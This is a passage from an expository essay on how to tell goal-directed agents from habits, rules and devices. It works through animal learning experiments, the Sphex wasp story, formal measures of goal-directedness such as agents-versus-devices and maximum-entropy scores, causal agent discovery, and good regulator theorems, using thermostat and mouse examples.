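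The model-based learner has stored that left leads to a pellet and right to sugar water. Back at the levers, it compares −1 with 0.6 and presses right on its first turn. The model-free learner still has 1 stored for the left lever, so it presses left. Suppose it corrects its stored values by the rule

new value = old value + ½ × (value of what follows − old value)

The learner's first press of the left lever puts a pellet in the tray. It still values finding a pellet at 1, so the left lever keeps its value. The learner then eats the pellet, and the value of finding one falls from 1 to 0. After the second press, the left lever's value falls halfway towards 0, to 0.5, and eating the second pellet lowers the value of finding one to −0.5. The left lever is now worth less than the right one, so the learner switches on its third turn, after eating two pellets that made it unwell.

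In an extinction test, it would never receive the −1. The empty tray would lower the stored value of pressing, but it would do the same for a learner whose pellets had stayed good, so experimenters compare two groups instead of just looking for a decline.

Each correction in the example is negative feedback that halves the error, which is the difference between a stored value and the value of what follows. Model-based learning also uses feedback, since the learner has to find out which lever produces which food and can correct its mistakes. Its advantage comes from keeping the worth of a food separate from the actions that produce it. When that worth changes, so does the value of every action known to lead to the food.

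*Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) describes a trade-off between planning and relying on stored values. Planning several steps ahead takes time and computation, but it uses information efficiently when circumstances change. Stored values allow quick choices with little computation, but they discard information about which outcome an action produced. Choosing between the levers in the devaluation test takes very little planning. A rat could pass using two short lists, one matching levers to foods and the other giving the present worth of each food, so it need not be picturing the future in any richer sense.

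### Habits that imitate planning

The two-step task lets researchers look for model-based choice on every trial, without making participants dislike a food. A person chooses between actions A and B. Action A usually leads to state *a* and action B to state *b*, but on 30 per cent of trials the destinations are swapped. In either state the person makes another choice, which may or may not earn money. The chances of payment drift between 25 and 75 per cent, so the person has to keep learning.

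Suppose someone chooses A, lands in *b* because of a swap, and wins. A simple model-free learner credits A and tends to repeat it. A planner raises its estimate of *b* and tends to switch to B, which usually leads there. After a win by the usual route, both tend to repeat their choice. Researchers therefore check whether the effect of a win depends on the route that led to it. According to Akam and colleagues, there is strong evidence that people who have been told how the task works plan their choices, though stored values may also have some influence.

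Planning brings little advantage in the two-step task. In simulations by Akam and colleagues, a planner won on 55.7 per cent of trials, a model-free learner on 55.8 per cent and random choice on 50 per cent. Simulations in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* also showed no advantage from planning. Akam and colleagues therefore studied a simpler version of the task, with more reliable routes and clearer differences in reward. In that version, the planner won on 64.9 per cent of trials and the model-free learner on 59.4 per cent.

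The simpler version created a new problem, because learners that never planned could look as if they did. Even the basic model-free learner produced the planner's pattern in the standard analysis. It tended to be more confident before trials on which it chose well, and good choices lead more often to wins by the usual route. A statistical correction removed this effect. It could not remove the effect of a cleverer habit, which consists of four rules:

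| What happened on the last trial | Next choice |
|---|---|
| Win in *a* | A |
| Win in *b* | B |
| No win in *a* | B |
| No win in *b* | A |

Someone who follows these rules will choose A, land in *b* by the unusual route, win and switch to B, just as a planner would. But the rules don't include where either action leads. They work because a win in *a* suggests that *a* is currently the better state, in which case A happens to be the right choice. A longer record would distinguish this habit from planning, because the habit's choices depend only on the last trial, while a planner's also depend on earlier ones.

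Another strategy, which is harder to detect, keeps a running estimate of which state is better and always makes the same choice when a given state seems better. In the simulations it won about as often as the planner and produced a very similar record. Akam and colleagues could tell the two apart only by fitting complete models of both to the sequence of choices. The opposite mistake is also possible. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* considers whether choices that seem to come from stored values may instead come from people treating a sequence of actions as a single unit.

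Changing the task can reveal some of these imitations. In *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection*, the usual destinations of the two actions occasionally switch. An agent following a fixed rule such as "after a win in *a*, choose A" then goes to the wrong place. A planner that has noticed the switch can combine the new routes with what it already knows about the rewards.

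### The wasp at the burrow

People have also used a much simpler test to expose behaviour that only looks deliberate. A female digger wasp of the genus *Sphex* brings a paralysed cricket to her burrow to feed her young, leaves it at the entrance and goes inside, as if to check that all is well. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and goes in again. In 1963 the engineer Dean Wooldridge reported that a wasp had once done this forty times. Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the story famous, and Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for mindless behaviour that looks intelligent.

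*The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traced the account to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who published it in 1879. Fabre reported forty repetitions by one wasp, but also that wasps in another colony of the same species dragged the cricket straight in after two or three attempts to fool them. Wooldridge's likely source was a popular biology book that described the forty repetitions and, in the same paragraph, an American wasp that behaved differently. Wooldridge left out the American wasp. George and Elizabeth Peckham, who studied her, moved her prey on several days. She changed her routine after four removals on two of those days and after seven on another.

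Later studies had equally mixed results. In a study published in 1985, Jane Brockmann tested 31 wasps, moving the prey to fifteen different positions. Twelve wasps repeated the visit all fifteen times, ten broke the routine by dragging the prey in, five gave up looking for it, and four didn't finish for other reasons. The visit may also serve a purpose, since some digger wasps turn round inside the burrow so they can come out head first and seize the prey. Brockmann thought going back in was almost certainly useful, because prey can get stuck if the wasp pulls it in backwards.

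Keijzer suggests that the story survived partly because people used it to support opposite conclusions. Fabre, who rejected evolution, took it to show that insects lack anything like a human mind. Wooldridge and Dennett used it to suggest that human minds are also mechanisms, only more complicated. Keijzer also thinks people stop seeing an animal as an agent when an experimenter seems to have complete control over it.

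His correction removes a bad argument that the wasp doesn't deliberate, but it doesn't show that she does. She could stop repeating the inspection because the urge to inspect fades each time she acts on it. Even forty repetitions would not have shown that she represents nothing, since an overtrained rat also repeats a useless response and may still know what that response used to produce. Moving the cricket can't settle the question, because it changes the cricket's location without changing its value to her.

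The Dutch biologist Gerard Baerends studied a digger wasp that looks after several nests at once and inspects each one before bringing it more caterpillars. He changed the contents of artificial nests and found that a single inspection affected how much food the wasp brought for the rest of that day and even the next. She was therefore using information about a nest she could no longer see. This is more than responding to a present stimulus, but remembering a shortage is not the same as comparing possible actions.

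Flexible behaviour can also make an animal seem to plan when it doesn't. A *Portia* spider seems to survey the ground before making a detour towards its prey, even when the route takes the prey out of sight. Okasha cites experiments showing that the spider decides where to go at each moment by a simple rule about the horizontal lines it can see. By following this rule, it takes a good route without planning the whole route.

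### A difference only of degree?

Some researchers doubt that deliberate choice and habit are separate kinds of control. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* derives both from a single principle that favours simple descriptions. The editorial *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* describes several papers that place habits within one system for controlling action. *There Are No Habitual Actions* argues that "habitual" properly describes the processes behind an action, because even a textbook habit probably involves both habitual and non-habitual processes. This view fits well with the behaviour of the mice that pressed for a bad reward but visited the tray less often.

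Each ingredient of deliberate choice also comes in degrees. The computer in the heated room could compare thousands of heating levels or only two, and it could look a day or a minute ahead, with a good or poor model of the walls. Devaluation rarely gives an all-or-nothing result, since rats usually keep pressing the lever a little for food they now dislike. Dennett would add that there is no hidden fact about whether an animal "really" chooses. Okasha thinks Dennett may be right, and points out that if behaviour that only seemed intentional passed every possible test, no experiment could show that it wasn't intentional. He also notes that a distinction with borderline cases can still have clear cases on either side.

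The graded results don't show whether the difference is only one of degree, because two separate processes that both influenced pressing would also produce them. The worked example gives a better reason to think it is more than that, because faster learning does not turn the model-free learner into the model-based one. Even if its stored values moved all the way to the value of what followed, the model-free learner would still eat two bad pellets before changing levers, because what it learns about the pellets can change the left lever's value only through further presses.

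A defender of the gradual view can reply with a case in which the computing happens before the choice. Suppose a learner chooses by stored values during the day and recalculates them each night from a model of which lever produces which food. If its pellets were devalued at noon, it would fail a devaluation test that evening and pass the same test the next morning, although it would choose by looking up a stored value both times.

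## Measuring how well a goal explains behaviour

An experimenter can make a rat's food worthless and watch what the rat does next, but an observer often has only a record of past behaviour. The observer can still ask whether a goal explains that record better than a fixed rule does. Dennett's case for the intentional stance depends on such comparisons. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) presents a way to calculate the probability that a system is an agent.

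### Agents and devices

The method describes the same behaviour in two ways. A device follows a rule that turns inputs into outputs, such as "turn right at a wall". An agent does whatever serves some goal, such as reaching a red balloon, apart from occasional mistakes. The observer doesn't know which rule or which goal to consider, so the method averages over many of each. The device mixture, M_d, is the weighted average of the probabilities that all the candidate rules give to the observed behaviour. The agent mixture, M_g, is the same average for the candidate goals. If the observer starts out thinking that agent and device are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

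P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device's next move in this grid depends on its last move and the kind of cell in front of it. There are 24 combinations of these and four possible moves for each, which allows about 280 trillion rules. There are only four goals, one for each balloon.

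Suppose the triangle moves right twenty times along an open row, and that each move is the only best one for reaching the red balloon and wrong for the other three. The device mixture gives the first move a probability of 1/4. After n identical moves in the same situation, it gives another a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 4), so the whole path has a probability of 1 in 1,771. The agent mixture gives the red balloon an initial weight of 1/4. It also gives every error rate equal weight, which makes the probability of twenty correct moves in a row 1/21 and that of the path 1 in 84. The probability that the triangle is an agent is therefore 95 per cent. A puck sliding across ice towards the balloon would get the same result, because this device mixture makes continued motion more probable only after repeated moves.

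The table gives some of the published results as negative log likelihoods. Each figure is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that a mixture gave to the path. A lower figure therefore means a better prediction, and a gap of 2.3 means about a tenfold difference in probability.

| Path of the triangle | Devices | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
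| Following the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 |

The device mixture gave the circular path almost 300 million times the probability that the agent mixture did. For the straight path, the agent mixture's probability was more than 900 times the device mixture's. The agent mixture still better explained an inefficient route to a balloon, which took 66 steps instead of 36. It scored 72.04 against 83.53 for the device mixture, where lower is better.

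The wall-following figures show only that no balloon explains the path. The triangle's goal could be to avoid walls, but that was not among the four goals tested. For the random path, giving each of the 100 moves a probability of 1/4 would score 138.6, which is better than either mixture. The calculation still gives a 92 per cent probability that the triangle is a device, because it assumes that one of the two mixtures must be right.

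Changing the set of agents can also reverse the result. On another path, the triangle headed for one balloon but turned towards a different one before reaching it. Devices scored 64.49, and agents with one fixed goal scored 92.14. When Orseau and colleagues let the agents change goals along the way, the agents' score fell to 30.30.

### Why the thermostat is on the border

A falling stone is easy to classify as a device because Newton's laws predict its path directly. If we predicted the path from a desire to reach the ground, we would still have to explain why the stone follows a parabola and not some other curve. The network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game go, is at the other extreme. It can play well by reacting only to the position on the board, without looking ahead. But describing it as a device takes a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win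 at go" takes a few words. Orseau and colleagues think the intentional stance strongly suits this network, although it does no search and so is not an optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense.

They place the thermostat on a "knife edge" between device and agent. It can be described as a device ("If the temperature is below the setting, start heating") or as an agent ("keep the temperature close to the setting"), and neither description is much simpler than the other. The comparison is also close for the heated room. Its rule needs two numbers, the gain K and the set point of 20. The utility function from the first section, which reproduces the room's resting temperatures, also needs two, the preferred temperature of 20 and the heating penalty of 100/9. But to predict the room's temperature from this utility function, the observer also needs to know how fast the walls leak heat. The goal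 description is therefore as simple as the rule only if that information isn't counted as part of the description.

The penalty for a description's complexity depends on the observer in other ways too. Suppose every extra bit in a program halves its starting weight. Any agent can then be rewritten as a device whose program includes a planner, so a goal can never explain behaviour better than the best rule by more than the penalty for the planner's length. Penalising computing time as well lowers the weight of devices that plan. But if agents' planning is not penalised, everything may start to look like an agent, so Orseau and colleagues suggest doubling the penalty for the length of agents' goals. They accept that the resulting probability is subjective and reflects what the observer knows and can compute.

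### Scoring a mouse

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) measures how much better a goal predicts behaviour than random guessing does. In the paper's simplest example, a mouse starts in the middle of a grid with cheese to its left or right with equal probability. The mouse can tell where the cheese is and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. Its supposed utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.

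The goal alone predicts a mouse that never goes the wrong way. To allow for less competent mice, MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of success that a mouse could have. For each level they take the policy that is as random as possible while still achieving it, so that the prediction assumes nothing about the mouse beyond its goal and its competence. These policies have the form

P(towards the cheese) = e^β / (e^β + e^−β)

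where β measures competence. When β is 0 the mouse chooses at random, and as β grows the probability approaches 1. The best prediction for this mouse is 0.8, which makes going towards the cheese four times as likely as going away. So e^2β = 4, and β is the natural logarithm of 2.

The score is the average logarithm of the probability given to what the mouse does, minus the same average for a coin toss:

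0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

This is the mouse's maximum entropy goal-directedness. A very large β perfectly predicts a mouse that always goes to the cheese, and since ln 1 is 0, that mouse scores 0.69. Doubling the utilities doesn't change the score, because halving β then gives the same prediction.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, with a negative β. MacDermott and colleagues defend this on the grounds that the score measures how unlikely the mouse's results are to be an accident, but they mention that the score could be made negative when results are worse than chance. The score also grows with the number of decisions. Ten perfect choices between left and right give a score of 6.9, so a score means little unless we know the size of the task.

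### Full marks for a fixed rule

A predicted probability can be at most 1, so a single choice among n options can score at most ln n, and a series of choices can score at most the sum of these amounts. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system reaches this maximum if its policy is the only optimal one for the utility function in question. Such a policy is deterministic. Because no other policy achieves the highest utility, it is also the most random policy that does, which makes it one of the policies used for prediction. It therefore predicts each of the system's choices with a probability of 1.

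This proof assumes nothing about how the system chooses. A mouse with two reflexes, "cheese on the left, go left" and "cheese on the right, go right", scores 0.69, the same as a mouse that imagines both outcomes and compares them. Suppose the computer that controls the heated room picks the one best heating level out of ten every hour for eight hours. It would score 8 ln 10, or 18.4. If someone copied its choices for every possible input into a table and connected the table to the heater, the table would also score 18.4. Someone who agrees with Dennett can accept this, but it means that the score can't be used to tell whether a system chooses deliberately.

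A system could also easily get the maximum score if the observer could choose any utility function. McGregor and colleagues showed that every deterministic rule is the only optimal one in some imaginary environment. Similarly, any deterministic policy gets the maximum score if the utility function can depend on the policy's actions. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by having the observer decide in advance which variables the utility function can depend on, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese.

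The choice of variables matters even when the actions are not among them. The length of the curtain rail in the heated room depends only on the temperature, and each temperature gives a different length. We can therefore rewrite any utility function for temperature as one for length, and if we allow every such function, the thermostat gets the same score for both. A related theorem covers chains of effects. If a bacterium's swimming affects its growth only through the oxygen it reaches, its score for oxygen is at least as high as its score for growth. MacDermott and colleagues consider this an advantage, because an observer can find evidence of a long-term goal without looking far into the future.

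### A windy cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tested their measure in CliffWorld, a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. On 30% of moves, wind pushes the agent one extra square up. The agent gains 10 points in the goal square, loses 10 on a cliff square and loses 1 anywhere else.

In one experiment, policies took the best move except for a fixed share of random moves. With the points just described as the utility function, the score was 2.4 for 10 per cent random moves, 0.20 for 50 per cent and almost zero for 90 per cent. When a small neural network searched for the utility function that best predicted each policy, the scores were 26.1, 2.9 and 0.09. The measure assumes that an imperfect agent avoids serious mistakes more than minor ones, but these policies made random moves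 as often beside the cliff as anywhere else. This probably explains the large gap between the two scores at 10 per cent.

The other experiment used optimal policies but made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to four. As the goal grew, the score for the actual points went from 37.8 to 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9. MacDermott and colleagues say the score fell overall because more policies do well when the goal is easy to reach, so success is weaker evidence of optimization. For the same reason, Yudkowsky's measure of optimization is lower when the target is larger. The scores from the search stayed between 32 and 36, because the policy always headed for the nearest goal squares and a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted it well. The search can miss the best utility function, so its result is a lower bound. For the one-square goal, it found a score of 34.3,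 less than the 37.8 from the actual points.

These were small experiments, and MacDermott and colleagues say that the calculation may be infeasible for large problems. It also requires running other policies in the same environment, so a record of behaviour is not enough. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if a different first move leads them to spend their time in different places. A low score may mean only that the observer measured the wrong variables. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat the score as evidence about a system's goals, and a low score does not show that the system has none.

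### Reversing the heater

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) objects that Orseau and colleagues' method might count a rock as an agent if it happened to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, because the method considers only what a system actually does. The rock would reduce the flow as much as anything could, but it wouldn't be trying to. The paper adds that the method struggles with very simple choices, because a rule for choosing between two options is already so short that describing it in terms of a goal can't make it shorter.

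By their own definition, a system is an agent if it would change its policy once its actions had different effects. The rock would stay the same if the pipe were wider. They contrast it with a mouse on ice. The mouse can try to go left or right, but it slips and ends up on the opposite side a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9. If the mouse tries to go right, it gets the cheese with a probability of

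0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

Now suppose the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse ends up on the wrong side three times in four. If the mouse tries to go right, its probability of success is now only 0.30, so it should try to go left. If it switches after it has had a chance to learn about the ice, it counts as an agent.

The test resembles contingency degradation, in which an experimenter changes whether pressing a lever produces food. If food still arrives during that test, an animal can pass it by ordinary learning from reward. The same is true here, because Kenton and colleagues let the mouse find out about the ice through repeated trials, so a model-free learner can pass as long as it keeps learning.

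To apply the test to the heated room, suppose an electrician reverses the heater, so that the signal that used to add heat now removes it. The thermostat still follows u = K(r − T). On a 5-degree night, the equation for the room becomes

dT/dt = −0.1(T − 5) − 0.9(20 − T)

The room used to be in balance at 18.5 degrees, but now it starts cooling at 2.7 degrees an hour. As the error grows, the thermostat raises its output, which cools the room faster. The temperature falls to 14.4 degrees after one hour and 5.2 after two, and the error grows from 1.5 degrees to 14.8. Only the limits of the machine would stop the fall. The thermostat could have prevented most of this by switching off, but its rule doesn't take into account how its output affects the room.

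Kenton and colleagues conclude that an existing thermostat is not an agent on its own, but is one when considered together with the process that created it. The designers would probably have built it to do the opposite if they had known that the machine would cool the room. A policy learned from rewards usually stays fixed after training, so it fails the test, but the training process passes because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment. In their view, simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

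Including the designers also helps with the curtain rail. Kenton and colleagues separate what an agent wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means by cutting the link between one effect and the next. The mouse would stop adjusting to the ice if being on the right no longer helped it get cheese. By contrast, the designers of the heated room's thermostat would build the same one even if curtain rails no longer expanded in the heat, so the length of the rail was never the thermostat's goal. Wright's historical account leads to the same conclusion, but here we reach it by asking what the designers would have done in other circumstances. The drawback is that much of the goal now belongs to the designers. A bottle cap and its designer together would also pass the test, because people would make a different cap for a different bottle.

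The reversed heater also shows a weakness in the unsigned version of MacDermott and colleagues' score. In a simple case, a thermostat in a cold room makes a single decision, whether to turn the machine on or off, and the utility is 1 if the room gets warmer and −1 if it gets colder. A thermostat that always turns the machine on scores 0.69 both before and after the reversal, because it now makes the worst choice as reliably as it used to make the best one. With the optional minus sign, its score after the reversal would be −0.69, which would show the failure.

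MacDermott and colleagues were inspired by the causal test, but they criticise it for giving only a yes or a no. They also object that someone must label some variables as mechanisms, meaning the settings that determine how other variables behave, such as the slipperiness of the ice. Whether the same mouse counts as an agent can depend on whether these labels are included. They concede that their own score may not hold in new conditions and suggest recalculating it after changing the environment, which would combine the two approaches.

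### Missing cheese and black holes

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that none of this measures goal-directedness objectively. They give a series of cases in support, mostly variations on the mouse example.

In one case, there is no cheese, so the mouse gets nothing whatever it does. Every policy is therefore optimal, and wandering at random looks the same as searching. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that the definition makes any agent goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence. MacDermott and colleagues had already proved that the score in such cases is zero. If all policies bring the same utility, the most random way to achieve it is to choose at random, and assuming that the mouse does this predicts its behaviour no better than guessing. Rajcic and Søgaard reply in a footnote that zero is then also the highest score available, so all behaviour is equally goal-directed towards the cheese.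 That is true, but a score of zero means that none of the behaviour is goal-directed towards the cheese by this measure.

The case is harder if the mouse really is searching for cheese. Like Scheffler's cat at the empty mousehole, it may want something that isn't there, and the score for getting cheese would not reflect that. An observer could put cheese in the grid on other days, or measure whether the mouse checks places where cheese is usually found. Both tests require information that the original record doesn't contain.

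Replacing the mouse with a stone is less of a problem. The stone can't move, so its random and optimal behaviour are the same. But a system with only one option can score at most ln 1, which is zero. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the theorem about influence may already cover the stone, and they use the example mainly to introduce a harder case.

In that case, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse falls into it whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard say that whether the mouse affects its utility depends on how we set up the model, because its choices can lead through different states that all have the same utility. But the score is zero under either setup, since every policy does equally well. It could become positive only if we gave the routes different utilities, for example because we thought the mouse preferred to fall in from the left, and then we would be measuring a different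 goal.

### Which cheese?

Rajcic and Søgaard's argument about granularity is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece or any cheese. It may want to eat now or to claim the cheese for later, and it may care only about the protein or about no longer being hungry. More generally, they ask how to distinguish a goal from the same goal with a further condition added, such as winning a tennis match from winning it by a certain margin.

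Experiments can distinguish many of these goals. We could swap the cheese for another piece, offer the protein separately or feed the mouse beforehand. The devaluation tests in the previous section distinguish goals involving food in this way, and Kenton and colleagues distinguish means from ends by cutting the link between one effect and the next. But after any finite series of experiments, some descriptions will still agree on everything tested. In CliffWorld, for example, the policy trained to reach any of four goal squares behaved as if only the nearest ones were its goal.

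This shows that behaviour may not determine exactly what a goal is, but the differences between goals need not all depend on the observer. If two goals predict different behaviour when someone swaps the cheese, attributing one to the mouse is a different claim from attributing the other, even if nobody has yet done the experiment. If two goals would predict the same behaviour under any change, Dennett would say there is nothing further to find out, whereas Fodor would look for a difference in the brain.

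Rajcic and Søgaard also add a second mouse. Each mouse's best move then depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculations quickly become too large to do. This is a serious practical obstacle, but a quantity can be objective even if it is hard to compute. They themselves say that failing to measure something is not evidence that it is absent.

### Looking inside

If behaviour leaves the goal open, the inside of the system might settle it. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, trained classifiers to recognise goal-directed policies. In small artificial worlds with ten states, they created some policies by optimising for randomly chosen rewards and others by choosing actions at random. They define the goal-directedness of a policy as

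G = P(policy | optimised for a reward) / P(policy | chosen at random)

A classifier trained on many examples of each kind can estimate this ratio. The most useful clue was whether a policy stayed where it was. Policies rated more goal-directed did this less often. Xu and Rivera also compared policies optimised for rewards in only a few states with policies optimised for rewards everywhere, since finding rare rewards should require looking further ahead. They then trained a similar classifier on the internal activity of language models, using training on a few words as a stand-in for rare rewards.

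Rajcic and Søgaard object that different systems can pursue the same goal by completely different internal means, so a classifier trained on some of them may fail on others. They add that part of a goal may lie outside the system. For example, if the only yellow things in a mouse's surroundings are cheese, the mouse can learn to look for yellow things without representing cheese. In their experiment with up to 1,000 small networks, each trained on one of two sorting tasks, a classifier given a network's weights identified its task no better than chance.

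The experiment is weak evidence against looking for goals inside a system. Many different sets of weights can make a network do the same thing, so a difference that is obvious in the network's activity or output may be hard to see in its raw weights. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the classifier may have been at fault, although a second type did no better. The networks also only sorted points into groups and never acted to bring anything about. Because systems can pursue the same goal by different internal means, one detector cannot work for all of them, but a separate detector might work for each. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), for example, Arghal, Chen and colleagues read an approximate goal location from the internal activity of a single language model as it moved through a grid.

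We could look inside the mouse and find that it follows yellow, and look at its surroundings and find that yellow things there are cheese. Both are objective facts, but we would call yellow the goal if we wanted to predict what the mouse will do when someone paints the cheese blue, and cheese the goal if we wanted to explain how the mouse stays fed.

### Relative to what?

Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using these measures as practical tools, provided that researchers state their assumptions and apply them in suitable settings. Abel and colleagues similarly argue that agency can be measured only relative to a frame, which must specify where the system ends and its surroundings begin, what counts as the source of its actions, which goals are meaningful and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. They mention the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which can belong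 to the person or to the surroundings depending on what the person is doing with it.

Kenton and colleagues' test classifies a thermostat as an agent only when the boundary of the system includes its designers, not when it is drawn around the device alone. They say that their results depend on which variables the model includes. For example, if the model leaves out what an agent really wants, the test will identify one of its causes as the goal.

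*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency depend on a perspective, when it should be a property of the system. It proposes examining how a system processes information, and reserves genuine agency for the highest of three classes of processing. Abel and colleagues could reply that the choice of which kind of processing matters is also part of the frame.

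A measurement can be relative to a frame and still be objective. For example, a passenger walking through a train has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the platform. Physicists can calculate one speed from the other, but Abel and colleagues have not yet defined their frames mathematically, and no comparable formula converts a verdict on the thermostat alone into a verdict on the thermostat with its designers.

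## Whether reducing error requires a model of the world

A thermostat seems to reduce error without any model, while the computer that could replace it works from a model of the walls. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, argued that the best regulators always model the system they regulate. A regulator is a system that keeps some variable or state within a set of acceptable values. If Conant and Ashby were right, a brain that efficiently regulates its owner's survival has to learn by forming models of its surroundings. An engineer managing the traffic around an airport could also start by modelling it, without worrying that the model might be unnecessary.

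### What Conant and Ashby proved

Their theorem involves events in the regulated system, the regulator's responses, and the outcomes that the two jointly produce. They count regulation as successful when the outcomes have the lowest possible entropy, a measure of how widely they are spread:

H = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

Here p(z) is the probability of outcome z. If the outcome is always the same, H is zero.

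Suppose half of all days are cold and half are mild, and a heater has a low and a high setting. The high setting brings a room to 20 degrees on a cold day and 23 on a mild day, and the low setting brings it to 20 on a mild day. If a regulator chooses high on cold days and tosses a coin on mild ones, the room is at 20 degrees on three quarters of days and 23 on the rest, so the entropy of its temperature is 0.81 bits. If the regulator always chooses low on mild days, the entropy falls to zero.

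The proof generalises this step. If a regulator sometimes responds to the same event in ways that lead to different outcomes, we can always lower the entropy by making one of those responses more frequent. An optimal regulator therefore chooses at random only between responses that lead to the same outcome, and we can drop all but one of these without changing the entropy. This leaves a rule that gives exactly one response to each event, such as "cold, high; mild, low".

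Conant and Ashby call a regulator that follows such a rule a model, because the rule maps the system's events to the regulator's actions. They admit that some optimal regulators are not models in this sense, but consider them unnecessarily complex. So the theorem covers only the simplest optimal regulators, although the paper's title refers to every good regulator.

A more serious problem is that the mapping can give the same response to every event. Suppose a cellar stays at 12 degrees in any weather as long as its heater is off. The simplest optimal rule is to leave the heater off, which contains no information about the weather. For this reason, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) argue in *General agents contain world models* that a policy without randomness is not meaningful evidence of a model. Low entropy also doesn't make an outcome good. By this measure, a heater that lets the room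 fall to exactly 5 degrees every night is as successful as one that keeps it at exactly 20.

The thermostat's rule, u = K(r − T), maps the room's temperature, T, to the heater's output, u. If such a mapping counts as a model, the thermostat has one, but the model does not include how fast the walls leak heat or what the temperature will be in an hour.

### A theorem about attributed beliefs

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, use a different idea of a model. They ask when an observer can interpret a regulator as having beliefs about its environment that it updates sensibly. At each time step, the regulator's internal state determines its action, the environment changes and returns a sensor reading, and the reading updates the regulator's state.

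In a simple example, a heater warms a room by one degree every minute while it is on, and the room cools by one degree every minute while it is off. At the end of each minute, a sensor reads "cold" if the room is below 20 degrees and "warm" otherwise. After a cold reading the heater is on for the next minute, and after a warm one it is off.

The observer first chooses a good set, the combinations of agent state and environment state that count as acceptable. Here it could be all combinations with a temperature from 18 to 22, whether the heater is on or off.

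The next step is to find a regulating set, a non-empty part of the good set that the system never leaves once it is there. One such set contains "on" at 18 or 19 degrees and "off" at 20, 21 or 22. With the heater on at 18, the room warms to 19, the sensor reads cold and the heater stays on. From 19, the room warms to 20 and the heater goes off. With the heater off at 20, the room cools to 19 and the heater comes on again. From 21 or 22, the room cools by a degree and the heater stays off. The agent is a good regulator if at least one regulating set exists.

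A belief map then attributes to the agent, in each of its states, the belief that the environment is in one of the states that the regulating set pairs with the agent's current state. When the heater is on, the attributed belief is that the room is at 18 or 19 degrees, and when it is off, that the room is at 20, 21 or 22.

These beliefs have to change consistently. Someone who knows the room is at 18 or 19 with the heater on can work out that it will next be at 19 or 20. If the sensor then reads warm, only 20 is possible. The heater turns off, and the belief attributed to it becomes "20, 21 or 22", which is vaguer than necessary but still includes 20. Virgo and colleagues allow an agent to forget information in this way, provided it never rules out something the evidence leaves open. The heater's other transitions also meet this condition.

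The observer also attributes a goal to the agent, using the good set to determine which environment states are acceptable for each state of the agent. Virgo and colleagues call the agent a subjective good regulator if its beliefs update consistently and always imply that its goal is met. The agent's beliefs must also allow at least one environment state in at least one of its own states, which excludes agents with no coherent beliefs at all.

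They prove that an agent is a good regulator, with a given good set and regulating set, exactly when it is a subjective good regulator with the corresponding goal and beliefs. The two definitions correspond part by part. The system never leaves the regulating set exactly when the beliefs attributed to the agent update consistently. The regulating set lies inside the good set exactly when those beliefs always imply success. The regulating set is non-empty exactly when some state of the agent has a coherent belief.

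The theorem covers systems without randomness, and it holds even when the agent cannot observe its whole environment. Because the good set can also concern the agent's own state, an animal that keeps its body temperature steady can be interpreted as having a model of its surroundings.

### The doorstop and the detective

The theorem also applies to a doorstop, which keeps a door open just by being there. A doorstop has only one state, so we can attribute only one belief to it, that the door is in one of the positions from which it will stay open. Gusts of wind don't change this belief. The thin wall in the first section, which warms the second room, is similar. It keeps the room between 18 and 19 degrees as long as the temperature outside stays between 0 and 10, but nothing in the wall needs to change. Virgo and colleagues call such interpretations trivial and see no need to take them seriously.

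Their contrasting example is a detective who looks for clues and questions witnesses until only one suspect is left. She might start with a butler, a cook, a gardener and a nephew, and keep a list of those she hasn't cleared. The regulating set pairs each list with the suspects on it. When a witness gives the cook an alibi, she crosses him out, and her attributed belief changes from four possible culprits to three. Any culprit is compatible with her goal while she is still investigating, but once she accuses the nephew, he must be guilty. She can be sure of staying in the good set only if she waits until one name is left. Both her beliefs and her success therefore depend on what she has found out.

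The heater is an intermediate case, with two beliefs that alternate as the room warms and cools. Virgo and colleagues attribute the difference to how closely an agent is intertwined with its environment, although they don't yet have a way to measure this. They also reject Conant and Ashby's advice that designers must always begin with a model, because a doorstop can be made without one.

### What the observer adds

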